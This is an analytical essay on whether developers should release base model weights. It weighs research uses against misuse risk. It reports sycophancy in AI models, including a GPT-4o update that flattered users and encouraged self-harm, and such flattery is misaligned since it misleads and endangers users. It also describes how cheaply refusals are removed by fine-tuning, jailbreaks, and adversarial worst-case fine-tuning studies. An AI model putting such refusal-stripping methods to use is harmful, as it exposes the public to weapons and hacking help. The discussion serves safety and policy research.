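For mathematics, the researchers compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The researchers concluded that the training made good solutions more likely without creating new ones, and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

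A model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right by luck, so the researchers also checked the reasoning behind the answers. Among the hardest problems the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 24 out of 25 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. The figure for the trained model was 23 out of 25.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where base and trained models differ. They trained a copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by reinforcement learning and tested both models on 120 AIME problems. The base model scored 10.00% and the trained one 19.32%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed.

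Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, yet the score rose to 18.44%, a gain equal to 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The opening mattered, as Wang and colleagues had also found. Making the base model begin with "Alright" brought the score to 13.23% with no other help, and the later substitutions added another 5.2 points. When the researchers used the base model's own favourite token at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.74%, so most of the gain came from the trained model's choices. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

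Other studies report similar results on easier tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests software agents on real programming tasks. A Qwen3.5 base model already edited code and ran tests in a large fraction of its attempts, but it was worse than the post-trained version at recovering from mistakes and finishing tasks. The two versions ran under different set-ups, so the comparison is only descriptive.

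There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, solved all of them after reinforcement learning. That experiment started from an instruct model, so it doesn't show whether the base model could have solved them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Mathematics and standard coding tasks are well covered in pretraining, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain there.

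The dispute isn't over, but neither side could have got this far with chat weights alone. Some questions about a stage of training, however, need only the checkpoint just before it. For programming and visual tasks, Yue and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models before and after reinforcement learning, because training straight from a base model was unstable on those tasks.

Base models are also useful in their own right. Social scientists have begun using language models to predict how people behave, and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models do this better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The differences are small, with average effect sizes of 0.11 for instruct models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they grew from one Qwen generation to the next while the base models improved. The best model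 overall was the Qwen2.5 72B base model, from 2024. The researchers note that base versions of the larger models in the latest Qwen generations are not available, so they could not test whether a newer large base model would do better.

Safety researchers use base models to find out which stage of training produces bad behaviour. Publishing a base also helps this research by letting other groups post-train it differently. Ai2 made its Tülu 3 models from Meta's Llama 3.1 base, so the same pretrained 8B model now exists with Meta's post-training and with Ai2's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses this shared base in a study of 13 checkpoints from five families, with a base and at least one descendant in each family. It tests each checkpoint on 81 versions of every question, most of which name one of the answer options to measure how much a suggestion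 changes the model's answer. If Meta had published only its chat version, Ai2 would have had to build on Meta's tuning, and the effects of the two groups' tuning would be hard to separate.

### Substitutes for public base weights

All of these uses are possible without a developer publishing its base weights. The developer could share the weights with approved researchers or let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, or researchers could study smaller, fully open models instead.

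Thinking Machines favours vetted access for safety researchers, including access to a model's internals, as one stage of a gradual release. This access would technically be enough for most of the studies above. Yue and colleagues needed many samples, and Zhang and colleagues needed to see both models' most probable next tokens, but neither experiment required public weights.

Researchers would lose their independence. The developer would decide whom to admit, and it might be slow to admit its critics. Research inside a company already has a similar problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's work on models that learn from narrow bad examples, such as incorrect advice, and then behave badly in general. To test whether safety training affects this, the researchers used a helpful-only variant of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It became about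 as misaligned as the safety-trained version. OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent a finding that its safety training made little difference here, but outsiders can't repeat the test on GPT-4o because its weights are not public. They can only try something similar on another model.

Thinking Machines also observes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. That is a good argument for openness, but it mostly applies to chat weights, since studying refusals requires a model that has learned to refuse.

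Hosted fine-tuning is a more serious alternative when the goal is customisation. The provider keeps the weights, and customers train the model through an interface with their own data and methods. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, says this keeps most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and cut off abusers. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but some commercial evidence supports it. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot confirms that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor did further pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning, and it used Kimi K2.5 through a hosted service run by Fireworks AI. Moonshot has published K2.5 only as a chat version. But Cursor had a commercial agreement, and the statement doesn't specify which checkpoint Cursor started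 from.

Hosting makes some research harder. The main AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues produced 1,920 answers with an average length of 6,217 tokens, and it ran both models at every token, or about 12 million times each. This took roughly 30 hours of processor time on their own machines. Through an ordinary interface, with a separate request for each token, it would be slow and probably expensive. A provider could build a better interface, but researchers would have to persuade it to support each new kind of experiment.

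Results are harder to reproduce with hosted models. A downloaded copy of Llama 2 will behave in ten years as it does today, while a hosted model may change or disappear. Thinking Machines counts the power to revoke access as a safety advantage, but revoking access may also prevent a later team from checking a result.

Fully open smaller models avoid these difficulties, and for much research they are better than a paired release. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares three successive post-training checkpoints of Ai2's 7B Olmo 3. Sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and then stayed level. With only a base and a finished chat version, the researchers could not have told which stage was responsible. The experiment by Lu and colleagues needed a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, which a paired release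 doesn't include either. Researchers who want to know how thinly pretraining covered a task also need the training data.

The models in the studies of reinforcement learning and sycophancy described here were also mostly small, from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Research on those questions is therefore a much stronger reason to publish small base models than to publish a flagship's base model.

Small models can't show what happens at larger sizes, though, and outside groups can seldom afford to train large ones. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports that the company spent $20 million over six months on a series of four models, ending with the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. It presents TrueBase, the checkpoint from before training on any instruction data, as one of the few that let researchers see what pretraining alone produces at that scale.

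Meta argued more broadly in *Llama 2* that publishing the models would spare other companies from repeating 3.3 million hours of processor time. Publishing only chat weights would also do this, because they contain the results of the same pretraining. The additional benefit of a base model is that other developers don't have to protect or undo someone else's tuning. For the Swallow team, that work meant a more careful recipe and some generated data, and its best Qwen3 model still came from chat weights. The saving may be larger for a team with less skill or computing power, or for one that wants behaviour very different from an assistant's, such as realistic predictions of what people will do.

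## The case for withholding or delaying base weights

Releasing base weights saves effort for people who mean harm as well as for honest developers. A base model has most of the knowledge of its chat version but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

A developer can't recall base weights after release. Once someone has downloaded them, the developer's only remaining control is a licence, and much of the safety work it reports concerns the chat version. Because a developer that waits can still publish later, advocates of withholding argue that it should wait when the risk is uncertain.

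### Knowledge without trained refusals

In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) got base models to carry out malicious instructions without any further training. The outputs could be as risky as those of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. They concluded that almost anyone could do this without special knowledge. Many people had assumed that base models were hard to misuse because they follow instructions badly, and the paper rejects that assumption.

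That study is unusual in dealing specifically with base releases. However, it dates from April 2024, when models had much less knowledge, and a risky output does not necessarily lead to a successful attack. The comparison also limits what the result can prove, because a skilled misuser could make a maliciously tuned model from the chat weights instead. The base model is therefore a shortcut, and how much it helps a misuser depends on how hard that tuning is.

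The refusals that some newer base models learn from their pretraining text are a weak safeguard, because the developer usually didn't intend them.

### No way to take it back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates irreversibility with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release the company can neither add protections nor revoke access.

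*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a proposal for tiered release, makes the same point: open-weight models have "no undo button". Both papers are about open weights in general. Neither argues for treating a base model differently from its chat version, and the point applies equally to both. Hugging Face has shown about 1.57 million downloads in a single month for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Downloads aren't users, but with that many copies in circulation, taking down the page would achieve little.

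A published model can also become more dangerous after release, as other people find better ways to train it. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), a newsletter post about Alibaba's models, notes that post-training for reasoning can raise a test score from around 40% to around 80%. Tests on release day therefore measure only what a base model can do with the methods available then. Meta published Llama 3.1 before reasoning training was common, and anyone can now apply such training to its weights. Chat weights can be trained further in the same way, though a base model has no earlier tuning for the new training to disturb.

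### Safety work that mostly concerns the chat version

The model card on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page, which is for the base model, describes safety training done for the instruct version. Meta collected hostile and borderline prompts for that version and worked on the tone of its refusals. The card gives separate capability scores for the base and instruct models, but no separate safety results. Meta promises new versions of only the tuned models as it improves their safety.

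Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The model card doesn't specify whether the testers used base or instruct models. If they used a chat model that refuses harmful requests, the results could make the base model look safer than it is. Testing a helpful-only variant, which is tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse, would give a better idea of the base model's capabilities. It might even exaggerate the danger, since a base model is harder to prompt for useful answers.

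In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta does tell users to add their own safeguards, and it recommends Llama Guard 3 and two other protective tools. It writes that its models are not designed for use in isolation and that developers should test and tune them for each application. But this advice covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, and the card has no special warning for people who start from the base model. A year earlier, in *Llama 2*, Meta had told such users to be particularly careful.

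### What a licence can do

Anyone who wants the Llama 3.1 base model has to share contact details with Meta and accept its licence. The licence defines "Llama 3.1" as the foundational language models together with their trained weights and code, and does not distinguish between pretrained and tuned versions. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) uses the same definition, and its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the same form.

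These licences also incorporate Meta's acceptable-use policy, as Llama 2's did. The Llama 3.1 policy forbids terrorism, weapons development, malware, fraud and many other uses. Users also may not pass off the model's outputs as human work. Meta may end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model.

Meta's terms treat some users differently. Besides the special rule for very large companies, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies rights in the multimodal models to individuals and companies based in the European Union. Meta could have added stricter conditions for the base model in the same way, such as requiring a stated research purpose or safety tuning before deployment, but it did not.

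Stricter terms would probably have helped only with people who respect licences. A licence can deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter a criminal who is already ignoring more serious rules. Meta can't terminate an agreement with someone it doesn't know is breaking it, and it receives no usage data from models running on private machines. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used in Chinese military work, although the licence forbids military use.

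Many newer base models lack even this protection because their licences, such as Apache 2.0, don't list forbidden uses. Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Amanda Brock, head of the trade body OpenUK, welcomed Meta's choice of Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer as a change to a true open-source licence with no commercial restrictions. If Meta ever published a base model on those terms, it would give up the last formal control over that model's use.

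### Releasing a base in stages

Developers need not withhold base weights permanently. Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages as evidence about its risks comes in. The stages are not a fixed sequence, and a model may never reach the last one. The company doesn't discuss base models separately, but its scheme extends easily to them, as in the last column of the table.

| Stage | What outsiders can do | What this could mean for a base model |
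|---|---|---|
| Monitored inference | Send prompts to a model that the provider hosts and watches | Text completion behind filters, at first for selected users |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model with their own data while the provider keeps the weights | Customers build products without another company's tuning |
| Vetted white-box access | Approved researchers examine the model's internals | Researchers compare the model before and after post-training |
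| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone can have the base, with the chat version or after it |

Early access gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use the model first. Thinking Machines compares this to the private warning that a security researcher gives a software company before publishing a flaw. Hosted fine-tuning also lets defenders build their own tools. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than prompting alone, though less than downloadable weights would.

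Delaying the release of a base model reduces risk more in some fields than in others. A software company can patch a flaw in weeks or months, and a base model released after the patch is less useful to an attacker. Biology has no patch that reaches everyone so quickly, so a delay of a few months would probably do little to reduce the risk from a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

Özcan and colleagues propose tying access to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded an agreed risk threshold but still had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, after applying much as they now do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. This arrangement would suit base models fairly well, because many of those who need one are researchers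 or specialist companies that could identify themselves. But a credentialed researcher's copy can leak, as happened with LLaMA.

A developer can also share only part of a model. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's server. Attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and it is not well understood how much a developer would have to withhold. Split deployment also slows down a language model, because the two machines have to exchange data for every token. Running a model on encrypted inputs is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest public base models.

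The two proposals differ on monitoring. Thinking Machines lists guardrails among the advantages of hosted fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues argue that developers who use hosted fine-tuning to rehearse an open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because they need to see what people would do without restrictions. This conflict is sharper with a base model. Strong filters would protect the public during the trial but hide much of the behaviour the trial was meant to reveal.

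If a developer publishes the chat weights six months before the base, it can't watch what people do with the downloaded chat model in the meantime, so it learns little beyond what researchers and victims report. The delay would still give defences time to improve and comparable models time to appear, but the developer would have to judge the base mostly on other people's evidence. It would learn more by hosting both versions before publishing either.

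Few developers seem to use staged deployment. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, though they caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process. Until somebody sets these criteria, developers can choose to delay a release for three months or indefinitely.

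### The reasons developers give

Microsoft has come closest to stating a safety reason for withholding a base model. A Hugging Face user, mrfakename, asked in the thread *Base model* whether the company would publish Phi-4's base model. A Microsoft representative answered that safety guidelines made this difficult, because a model without post-training "can say unwanted things". The representative added that Microsoft had no final plans but was trying.

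This worry is narrower than the one in the case for withholding. "Unwanted things" sounds more like offensive text that might embarrass Microsoft than help with a weapon. The worry also reverses Microsoft's attitude when it published Phi-2 untuned. And the remark is one employee's answer on a forum, which is weak evidence of company policy. Microsoft had no plan to publish the base models for Phi-3 or Phi-4-mini, and it gave no reason when leestevennz asked about the first in *Is there a plan to release the pretrained base model for Phi-3?* or when mrfakename asked about the second in *base model*.

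Alibaba's users have also looked for base models that the company had not released. A thread by ricardo-rei, *No base model*, concerns Qwen3-Next. According to the model card, its 80-billion-parameter base outperforms an older one at a tenth of the training cost, but users found that Alibaba had not published this base. Nobody from the company replied. In August 2026, wping asked for the base of Qwen3.8-27B in *Base model, PLEASE!!!*. Another user answered that it was the same as the base of Qwen3.5-27B, then discovered that Alibaba had not released that one either.

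No reason was stated, so the motive could be commercial, most obviously to prevent copying. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that releasing gpt-oss could let competitors train their own models on its outputs and work out how OpenAI had made it, a major danger that OpenAI's model card left out. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government about this sort of copying, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

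Meta once used its licences to restrict copying. According to its answers to developers, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 terms barred people from using the models or their outputs to train other AI models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this as long as the new model credited Llama. Meta thus published base weights on increasingly relaxed terms for two years, which suggests that fear of copying does not always prevent a base release.

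Fear of copying also only partly explains withholding the base, because competitors can learn a lot from the chat version alone. Mowshowitz was worried about gpt-oss's written reasoning, which only the post-trained model produces. Withholding the base stops competitors from comparing the two versions to see what post-training changed, as researchers do, and from adding their own post-training to an expensive pretrained model and selling the result. This fits Alibaba's decision to withhold the bases of its two biggest Qwen3 models, a decision that Interconnects called surprising.

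Interconnects points out that no laboratory has published research on what makes a base model useful to others, so developers presumably shape theirs for their own post-training. A company might also hold back a base model because it reasonably thinks that a checkpoint trained heavily on mid-training data would disappoint people who wanted a plain text predictor.

A developer that withheld base weights mainly for safety would presumably withhold those of its most dangerous models and explain the risk it had found. No developer has publicly done both. The safety argument may still be right, but developers' behaviour so far gives it little support.

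### Large laboratories and other people's base models

Critics argue that withholding base weights favours the companies that can afford to pretrain, because they keep their own base models while everyone else has to build on finished assistants or ask for permission. In an August 2026 essay quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Zuckerberg calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Casper and colleagues, who want better safeguards, also warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

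Withholding only the base model restricts outsiders much less than closing the model entirely, because anyone can still run the chat version privately, modify it and build products on it. It hurts a smaller group, such as academic laboratories that study training and start-ups with their own post-training methods, but this group is the most likely to produce an independent rival to the large companies.

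Staged access could make the imbalance worse. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that access schemes need continuing money, staff and infrastructure. Meta or Google could easily pay for these, but Ai2 or Arcee might find it cheaper to publish nothing, or to publish everything without stages. An independent body that vetted researchers for many developers would spread the cost and prevent companies from turning away their critics. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to help set common thresholds, but somebody would still have to build a shared access scheme for base weights.

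The other main objection is that people intent on misuse can download another developer's base model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. One company's restraint does little if its competitors don't share it. Mowshowitz, a critic of open releases, concedes that releasing a model adds little danger when others have already released equally dangerous ones.

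Judging a release by comparison with existing models can justify a long series of small steps. If every developer allows itself a model 5% more dangerous than the best one already public, ten successive releases raise the danger by 63%. thezvi describes this sort of ratchet, and Özcan and colleagues call the comparison with existing models a moving target. A fixed upper limit on danger would stop the increase for any developer that kept to it, whatever others had released.

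The objection that misusers can download another base model is close to decisive for a model well below the best public bases. Withholding Muse Glimmer's base keeps little from a misuser who can download the base of Gemma 4 31B. The objection is weaker for Muse Spark Open, which Meta presents as the most capable American open-weight model. DeepSeek V4's base is public, but Meta is better placed than anyone outside the company to test whether it would serve a misuser as well as Muse Spark Open's base.

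## Whether base weights add risk when safety tuning can be removed

Releasing a model's chat weights is itself risky, because anyone who has them can remove the model's refusals. On this view, withholding the base weights adds very little protection, since someone intent on misuse can make an unrestricted model from the chat weights or download one that somebody else has made.

Whether base weights add risk is a question of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that marginal-risk comparisons can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish. In a paired release, comparing the base model with the official chat version exaggerates the risk the base model adds. The fairer baseline is the most dangerous model that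 a malicious user could make or download once the chat weights are public.

### How cheaply refusals come off

Researchers have tried to make safety tuning harder to undo, with little success so far. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning at most. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

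The altered model also retains its knowledge. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) altered several open chat models and tested them on hazardous chemistry. The altered models scored about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions and refused far less often. The paper argues that anyone can use the released version to recover the model as it was before safety work, with minimal effort.

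Most misusers don't have to remove safety tuning themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and another 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals. Output rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. Deleting one upload achieves little, since other accounts have usually copied it.

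Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs traced to Western developers, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of those it traced to Chinese developers. These counts are rough because they cover web pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and an AI classifier sorted them. A listing also doesn't prove that a model works well. The supply skews towards small models, with 41% of the entries having between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

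Some official chat versions comply with many harmful requests without being altered. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in their harmful benchmark, so withholding the base version of a model like that would prevent almost no misuse.

### Three starting points

Someone who wants to misuse an open model can start with the base model, the official chat version, or a chat version that a third party has altered.

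| Starting point | What the misuser already has | What the misuser still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretrained knowledge, usually without deliberate refusal training | Get it to follow instructions, and add tool use and reasoning if the task needs them |
| Official chat version | The same knowledge plus instruction following, and in newer models tool use and trained reasoning | Evade or remove the refusals |
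| Altered chat version | Roughly the abilities of the official version, with few refusals | Find a good copy and put up with any damage from the alteration |

A base model saves a misuser the cheapest job in the table, removing refusals, but not the most expensive one. Some newer base models refuse often, so even the cheapest job may remain. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports refusals in pretrained Qwen models. In its tests, the 7B base version of Olmo 3 refused 33% of the time under a jailbreak, a technique meant to get past refusals.

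How much more work a base model needs depends on the task. Simple instruction following is easy to add, as Stanford's Alpaca showed. Getting a model to work reliably as an agent is much harder, and the Qwen3.5 base model lagged behind its post-trained version at this.

Altered chat versions can be unreliable for misuse too. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) compares popular third-party versions with the models they came from on harmful programming requests. Most were more harmful than the originals, but they still often gave warnings or suggested harmless alternatives, so a misuser may have to try several versions.

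The one direct study of base-model misuse, by Wang and colleagues in April 2024, compared base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with maliciously tuned ones. Newer studies, such as *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, compare base models with official chat versions. They measure how much post-training increases refusals, but someone choosing a model to misuse would want to know how the base model compares with a chat model whose safety tuning has been removed.

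### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published the most thorough test of what a capable misuser could do with open chat weights. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The researchers imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This adversary couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further, so the researchers started from a nearly finished chat version rather than the base model.

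For "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers made a helpful-only variant of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They also trained one version to perform as well as possible in biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared these models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

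The next table gives the results of the four internal biology tests. The expert scores come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' consensus | Below | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
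| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below o3, level with the three open models |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival open models the same hostile fine-tuning, so the comparison understates what those models could do. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI considered this when deciding to release it.

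The sources of the gains matter more than the final scores for judging whether base weights add risk. The released model scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused them. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. A base model would have answered without any work to remove refusals, but a misuser would have had to teach it to use the browser.

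Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's results on hacking tests, because it never refused the test tasks. According to OpenAI, the specially trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too soon. Post-training is meant to correct these weaknesses, so a base model would probably have done worse.

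METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR notes that the test did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to use. This leaves a gap for base models, because such a company is one of their most likely users.

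A base model might help such a company add knowledge. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining could raise harmful capabilities more than their reinforcement learning did, and the Swallow team's experience with Japanese suggests that further pretraining is easier from a base model.

But they also found a reason to doubt that adding biology data would help quickly. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. If halving the data made so little difference, adding more might not help much either. This evidence doesn't cover base models from which the developer has removed far more of the dangerous material.

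The study's absolute results are dated because open models have improved a great deal since August 2025 and o3 is no longer near the frontier. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually cross OpenAI's threshold for High capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. METR reports that OpenAI would not disclose the exact thresholds it used for biology, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came.

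### The safety gap in Llama 3

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has measured how much safety tuning holds back models of different sizes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E = A \times C$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and $C$ is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is $E$ after someone has removed the safeguards minus $E$ before.

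The table gives the biology results for five Llama chat models, all altered by the same general method. The products and gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Llama model | Accuracy, original → altered | Compliance, original → altered | Product, original → altered | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3.2 3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
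| 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 3.1 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The alteration left accuracy almost unchanged, so Meta's safety tuning had suppressed the models' answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. It does widen from the smallest model to the largest, but it shrinks between 8B and 70B because the official 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. The product for the altered models, which is closer to what a misuser would get, rises with each increase in size.

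Removing a chat model's safety tuning can make it worse at ordinary tasks. With one method, the 1B model's quality score on harmless trivia questions fell from 0.80 to 0.58, but the 405B model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Another method raised compliance to at least 98% in the 8B and 70B models and left their trivia scores almost unchanged, but it didn't produce a good 405B version. So for large models, this damage gives someone planning misuse little reason to prefer the base model.

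Further training with no harmful purpose also weakened refusals. In one such test, the 8B model's compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from almost zero to 86%. A company that customises a chat model and publishes the result could therefore unintentionally release another model that rarely refuses.

The product of accuracy and compliance is a crude measure. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions, and a model that answers harmless questions about a subject well might still give poor help with a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only chat models, so their figures cover two of the three starting points.

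### A worked example

The same measure can cover a base model if $C$ counts only requests that the model answers. Refusals, further questions and nonsense then all count as failures.

Suppose that one pretrained model underlies every version in the next table. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

| Version (illustrative) | Accuracy $A$ | Requests answered $C$ | Product $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
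| Official chat version | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Base, as downloaded | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Base, after the misuser's own instruction training | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Third party's altered chat version | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Next to the official chat version, the downloaded base looks eight times as dangerous. But a misuser who can get the altered chat version has no use for the base, even after training it. The base's marginal contribution for a misuser with budget $b$, meaning a given amount of money, skill and time, is

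$$\Delta(b) = \max\bigl(0,\; E_{\text{base}}(b) - E_{\text{other}}(b)\bigr)$$

$E_{\text{base}}(b)$ is the best result the misuser can reach from the base model within budget $b$. $E_{\text{other}}(b)$ is the best result from anything else, including altered chat versions and other developers' models. In the example, $\Delta$ is zero with or without the extra training.

Now suppose the developer makes refusals very hard to remove, and the best altered copy answers only 30% of requests. Its product is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. If no other model does better, the same base now offers a way around the developer's best protection, adding 0.08 for someone who can't train it and 0.44 for someone who can.

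The difference between $E_{\text{base}}$ and $E_{\text{other}}$ for the same model family, on the same harmful tasks and at the same budget, would therefore settle whether base weights add risk. FAR.AI's work supplies part of $E_{\text{other}}$. A developer could measure $E_{\text{base}}$ by giving one test team the base weights and another the chat weights, with equal time and computing power.

Performance on long tasks should be measured by the share of tasks completed, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a task has twenty steps and the model must get each one right, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one that succeeds at 80% finishes about 1%. These rates are also invented, but they show why a base model that answers single questions nearly as well as an altered chat model could still be much worse at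 hacking.

### Who could still gain from a base release

Zhang proposes describing possible misusers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Technical skill matters most here, because someone who chooses the base model doesn't have to remove safety tuning but does have to get useful answers from a model that hasn't been tuned for chat.

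Novices would gain the least from base weights. Someone with no training in machine learning can download an altered chat model and ask it questions in plain language, while a base model is harder to use and less reliable. Convenience seems to matter a great deal to people who build applications. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used altered models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Dolphin, one family of altered models, powered 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular tool lets people install it with a single command.

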